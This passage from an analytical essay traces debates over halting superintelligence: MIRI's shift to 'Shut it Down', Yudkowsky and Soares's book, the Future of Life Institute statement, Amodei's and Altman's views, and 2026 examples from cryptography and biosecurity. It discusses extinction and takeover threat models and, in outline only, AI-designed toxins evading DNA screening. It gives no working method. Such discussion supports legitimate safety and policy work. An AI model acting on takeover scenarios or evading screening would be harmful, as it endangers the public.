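MIRI's staff also expected to have little time. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. One researcher, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with MIRI's new priorities. She thought MIRI was better at research than at publicity, and that governments and laboratories needed stronger technical evidence and workable safety standards more than they needed philosophical arguments.

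The update called efforts of this kind very unlikely to save humanity, but better than any other plan MIRI knew of. By May, Duleba (2024) had shortened the objective to "Shut it Down" in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. In December, MIRI (2024) told its supporters that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was extremely likely without an international effort to suspend the most advanced AI research.

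Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they say that stopping might not be very hard, which is more hopeful than the update. The two are compatible if stopping would be easy once world leaders understood the danger but leaders are unlikely to understand it in time. Yudkowsky and Soares do call leaders' failure to realise the danger the main obstacle.

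### What Yudkowsky gave up and what he kept

Yudkowsky changed his advice completely but kept most of his beliefs about superintelligence:

| Question | His answer in 2008 | His answer by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can people halt AI? | Only if everyone cooperates, so in practice no | Yes, if the major powers agree and enforce it |
| Who should build the first superintelligence? | A group that knows how to make it Friendly | Nobody, until people know far more |
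| How many attempts will they get? | One | One |
| Would a well-designed superintelligence be good for people? | Yes | Yes |
| Should people enhance human intelligence? | Yes, but without waiting for it | Yes, and a halt would give them time |

He kept part of the unanimity argument. He still thinks one careless project could kill everyone, which is why he wants governments to be ready to bomb a data centre. But he now thinks a coalition strong enough to coerce the rest could make unanimous consent unnecessary. This is more realistic than it seemed in 2008, but only while dangerous projects need large clusters of chips.

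He also gave up the idea that a careful builder could save the world by building superintelligence first. On the website, he and Soares argue that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people win the race, since nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers want. They consider AI companies worse placed than the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who understood their machine well and had a safety manual, though they ignored it. If he and Soares are right, a reckless company's rivals have no reason to race it. But someone who thinks a careful company has even a modest chance of success still has a reason to race, as in Grace's game.

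Unlike Joy, Yudkowsky did not want to give up the technology for good. MIRI wrote in its update that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. MIRI's chief executive said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might bring abundance that would otherwise be impossible. They still held the earlier hope that AI could bring great benefits, but put it off to a later date.

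### Smarter people instead of a machine

The update also says that Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not try to align a superintelligence at their present level of ability. They think people should first make some humans more intelligent, perhaps by uploading them, and leave the problem to those humans. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement to the 2025 book, suggests making them one or two steps more intelligent than Einstein or John von Neumann.

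They want enhancement to improve researchers' judgement as well as their ability. Alchemists sincerely believed that they were close to turning lead into gold, and scientists today get attached to theories that turn out to be wrong. That habit could be fatal in aligning a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would almost never expect an idea to work when it would not. Like Vinge, they also expect such people to start with ordinary human motives.

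This comes close to the plan that Wei Dai had long recommended, to delay AI until a generation of geniuses could work on it. Yudkowsky's main objection in 2008 was that enhancement would take too long, and a halt removes that objection. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another of the supplements, he and Soares insist that enhancement is no substitute for a halt, because enhanced people could never keep up with a superintelligence and would need years or decades to work on alignment without competition.

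The plan still depends on somebody recognising when the enhanced researchers are right. Outsiders could test them on other hard problems and check how often their confident answers are correct, but alignment may be unlike any problem used in the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear that such a group would seize power. They propose choosing people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and giving them a well-designed institution to work in. They are not certain the plan would work, and they say that readers who dislike it can still support a halt.

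### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably.

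Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands of other people also signed the statement. Signatories disagreed about what it meant. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures, while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings fit the text, since a ban with an exit condition is also a safety requirement. But a government would have to know which projects to close while the ban lasted, and the statement does not specify how close to superintelligence a developer may come or what should happen to one that goes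 further.

The first condition would have blocked the Singularity Institute's early plan, in which a few researchers would have judged their own design. It may also be hard to meet, because scientists could want evidence from systems nearly as capable as a superintelligence before they agree, and building those systems might be almost as dangerous. The second condition addresses Hanson's complaint that nobody had asked the rest of humanity, by giving the public a right to refuse even a superintelligence that every expert considers safe.

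The institute published a US poll with the statement. Of the respondents, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their own country to win the race. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for the statement's first condition, though the poll did not ask respondents to choose between a halt and a faster cure for cancer.

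### What the companies promise

Many of the people behind the statement want narrower AI tools for medicine and industry. AI companies reply that much more powerful systems would bring much greater benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, which could design experiments as well as analyse their results.

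Amodei reasoned that a few discoveries, roughly one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. The same people often make several of them, and some could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He concluded that more talent would speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. He doubted that it could produce a century of progress in one year, because cells take time to grow and laboratories take time to build.

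This forecast is more careful than Yudkowsky's week-long route to nanotechnology, but it mostly concerns disease rather than extinction. If AI speeds up all of biology equally, the next ten years could also bring a century's worth of new ways to make germs, not just cures.

Amodei was less hopeful about war and politics. He saw no strong reason to think AI favours peace or democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported its aims. In 1986, Drexler had likewise wanted democracies to build their shields before anyone else could build weapons.

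By January 2026, Amodei sounded more worried. He wrote that AI could help individuals kill millions of people, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and that authoritarian governments with AI terrified him. He named AI companies as the next danger after those governments. He still argued for limited rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger, and warned that extreme demands cause a backlash. He thought it was impossible to stop AI, or even slow it substantially, because the recipe was too simple, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could enforce an agreement.

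This argument is in some tension with the entente strategy. If democracies can hold China back by controlling chips, then chip controls might also be a way to enforce a halt. Amodei could answer that a coalition needs only a temporary lead, whereas a halt has to stop every large cluster for decades. The distinction is fair, but it suggests that a slowdown of a few years is feasible, and by September he was calling for the industry to slow down.

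In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman instead proposed solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, without concentrating it in any one company or country. His first step resembles the statement's first condition, but the statement would forbid companies to go on until they had met it.

### Software security in 2026

The best evidence that AI can protect people comes from software. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it had to fix bugs first. Such proofs used to take experts years. The operating system core seL4, which Peterson and colleagues offered as a model of secure software, required 20 person-years. Making proofs easier to produce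 removes one of the main reasons for not using secure software, although each proof covers only the properties that somebody has specified.

Attackers were using AI too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. AI made their existing methods faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency thought that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

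In most of these cases the defence existed long before the attack, but the victims had not put it in place. Better AI may find more weaknesses and write more fixes, but a fix protects only the people who install it. An attacker can start using a new tool the same day, while a hospital may have to test an update on hundreds of machines. This is a problem for Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses, because he assumed defenders would respond quickly enough to keep the damage small.

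Cryptography is harder to classify. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December) said that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and withheld the details. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that the British agency had confirmed the discovery was valid.

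Here the warning seems to have come before the harm, and from companies that chose not to exploit what they knew. That supports the claim that it matters who is ahead. But the two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others with similar models could do the same. If a hostile group finds the weaknesses in nine months and a bank takes two years to replace its systems, the group has fifteen months to attack. Replacing the systems also doesn't protect secret messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

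### The same test in biology

Protein design offers a similar example of both benefit and risk. OpenAI's general-purpose models contributed to the proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests in November 2026, a possible first step towards new drugs. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft used AI design programs to disguise dangerous proteins, including toxins. The software that DNA sellers use to check orders for dangerous sequences missed many of the disguised ones. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team tested the sequences only on computers and did not make the toxins.

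Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario depended on an AI ordering DNA by e-mail, so this tests one of its steps. Defenders found the gap before any known attacker did, and most of the repair was a software update. But 3% is a large gap if an attacker can try many designs, and some suppliers may not screen their orders at all.

A germ that has escaped is harder to deal with. Amodei noted that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and thought about two months should have been enough. An epidemic that starts with 100 people and doubles every week would infect about 50,000 people after nine weeks and, if nothing slowed it, everyone in about six months. A vaccine ready in two months could stop it if factories could produce enough doses quickly, but one that took nine months would arrive too late. AI may help design a vaccine in days, but trials and production would still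 take most of the time. Attackers therefore have a larger advantage in biology than in software.

### From present systems to superintelligence

None of these results involved a superintelligence. The attackers were people with AI tools, and the defenders had tools of similar quality. A hostile superintelligence might be far more capable than any system defending against it, as Yudkowsky fears. A friendly one might prevent attacks that no present system could stop, but nobody has observed either case.

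Claude's proofs succeeded under conditions that may not hold for alignment. Engineers can define a memory error exactly, and a separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people cannot check an AI's proposal for aligning a superintelligence this way, because nobody can state precisely what the proposal must achieve. The proofs are therefore better evidence for Drexler's old hope that technical AI could strengthen human defences than for Yudkowsky's old hope of a superintelligent guardian.

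Supporters of a halt can point out that all this help came without a superintelligence, so people could keep much of it and still stop development. Opponents can answer that finding the weaknesses in cryptography required new, unreleased models, and that a company that had stopped earlier would not have found them and could not have warned anyone. A halt that covered everyone would have kept such models from attackers too, but if it had covered only the most careful companies, the first people to find the weaknesses might have kept them secret and used them.
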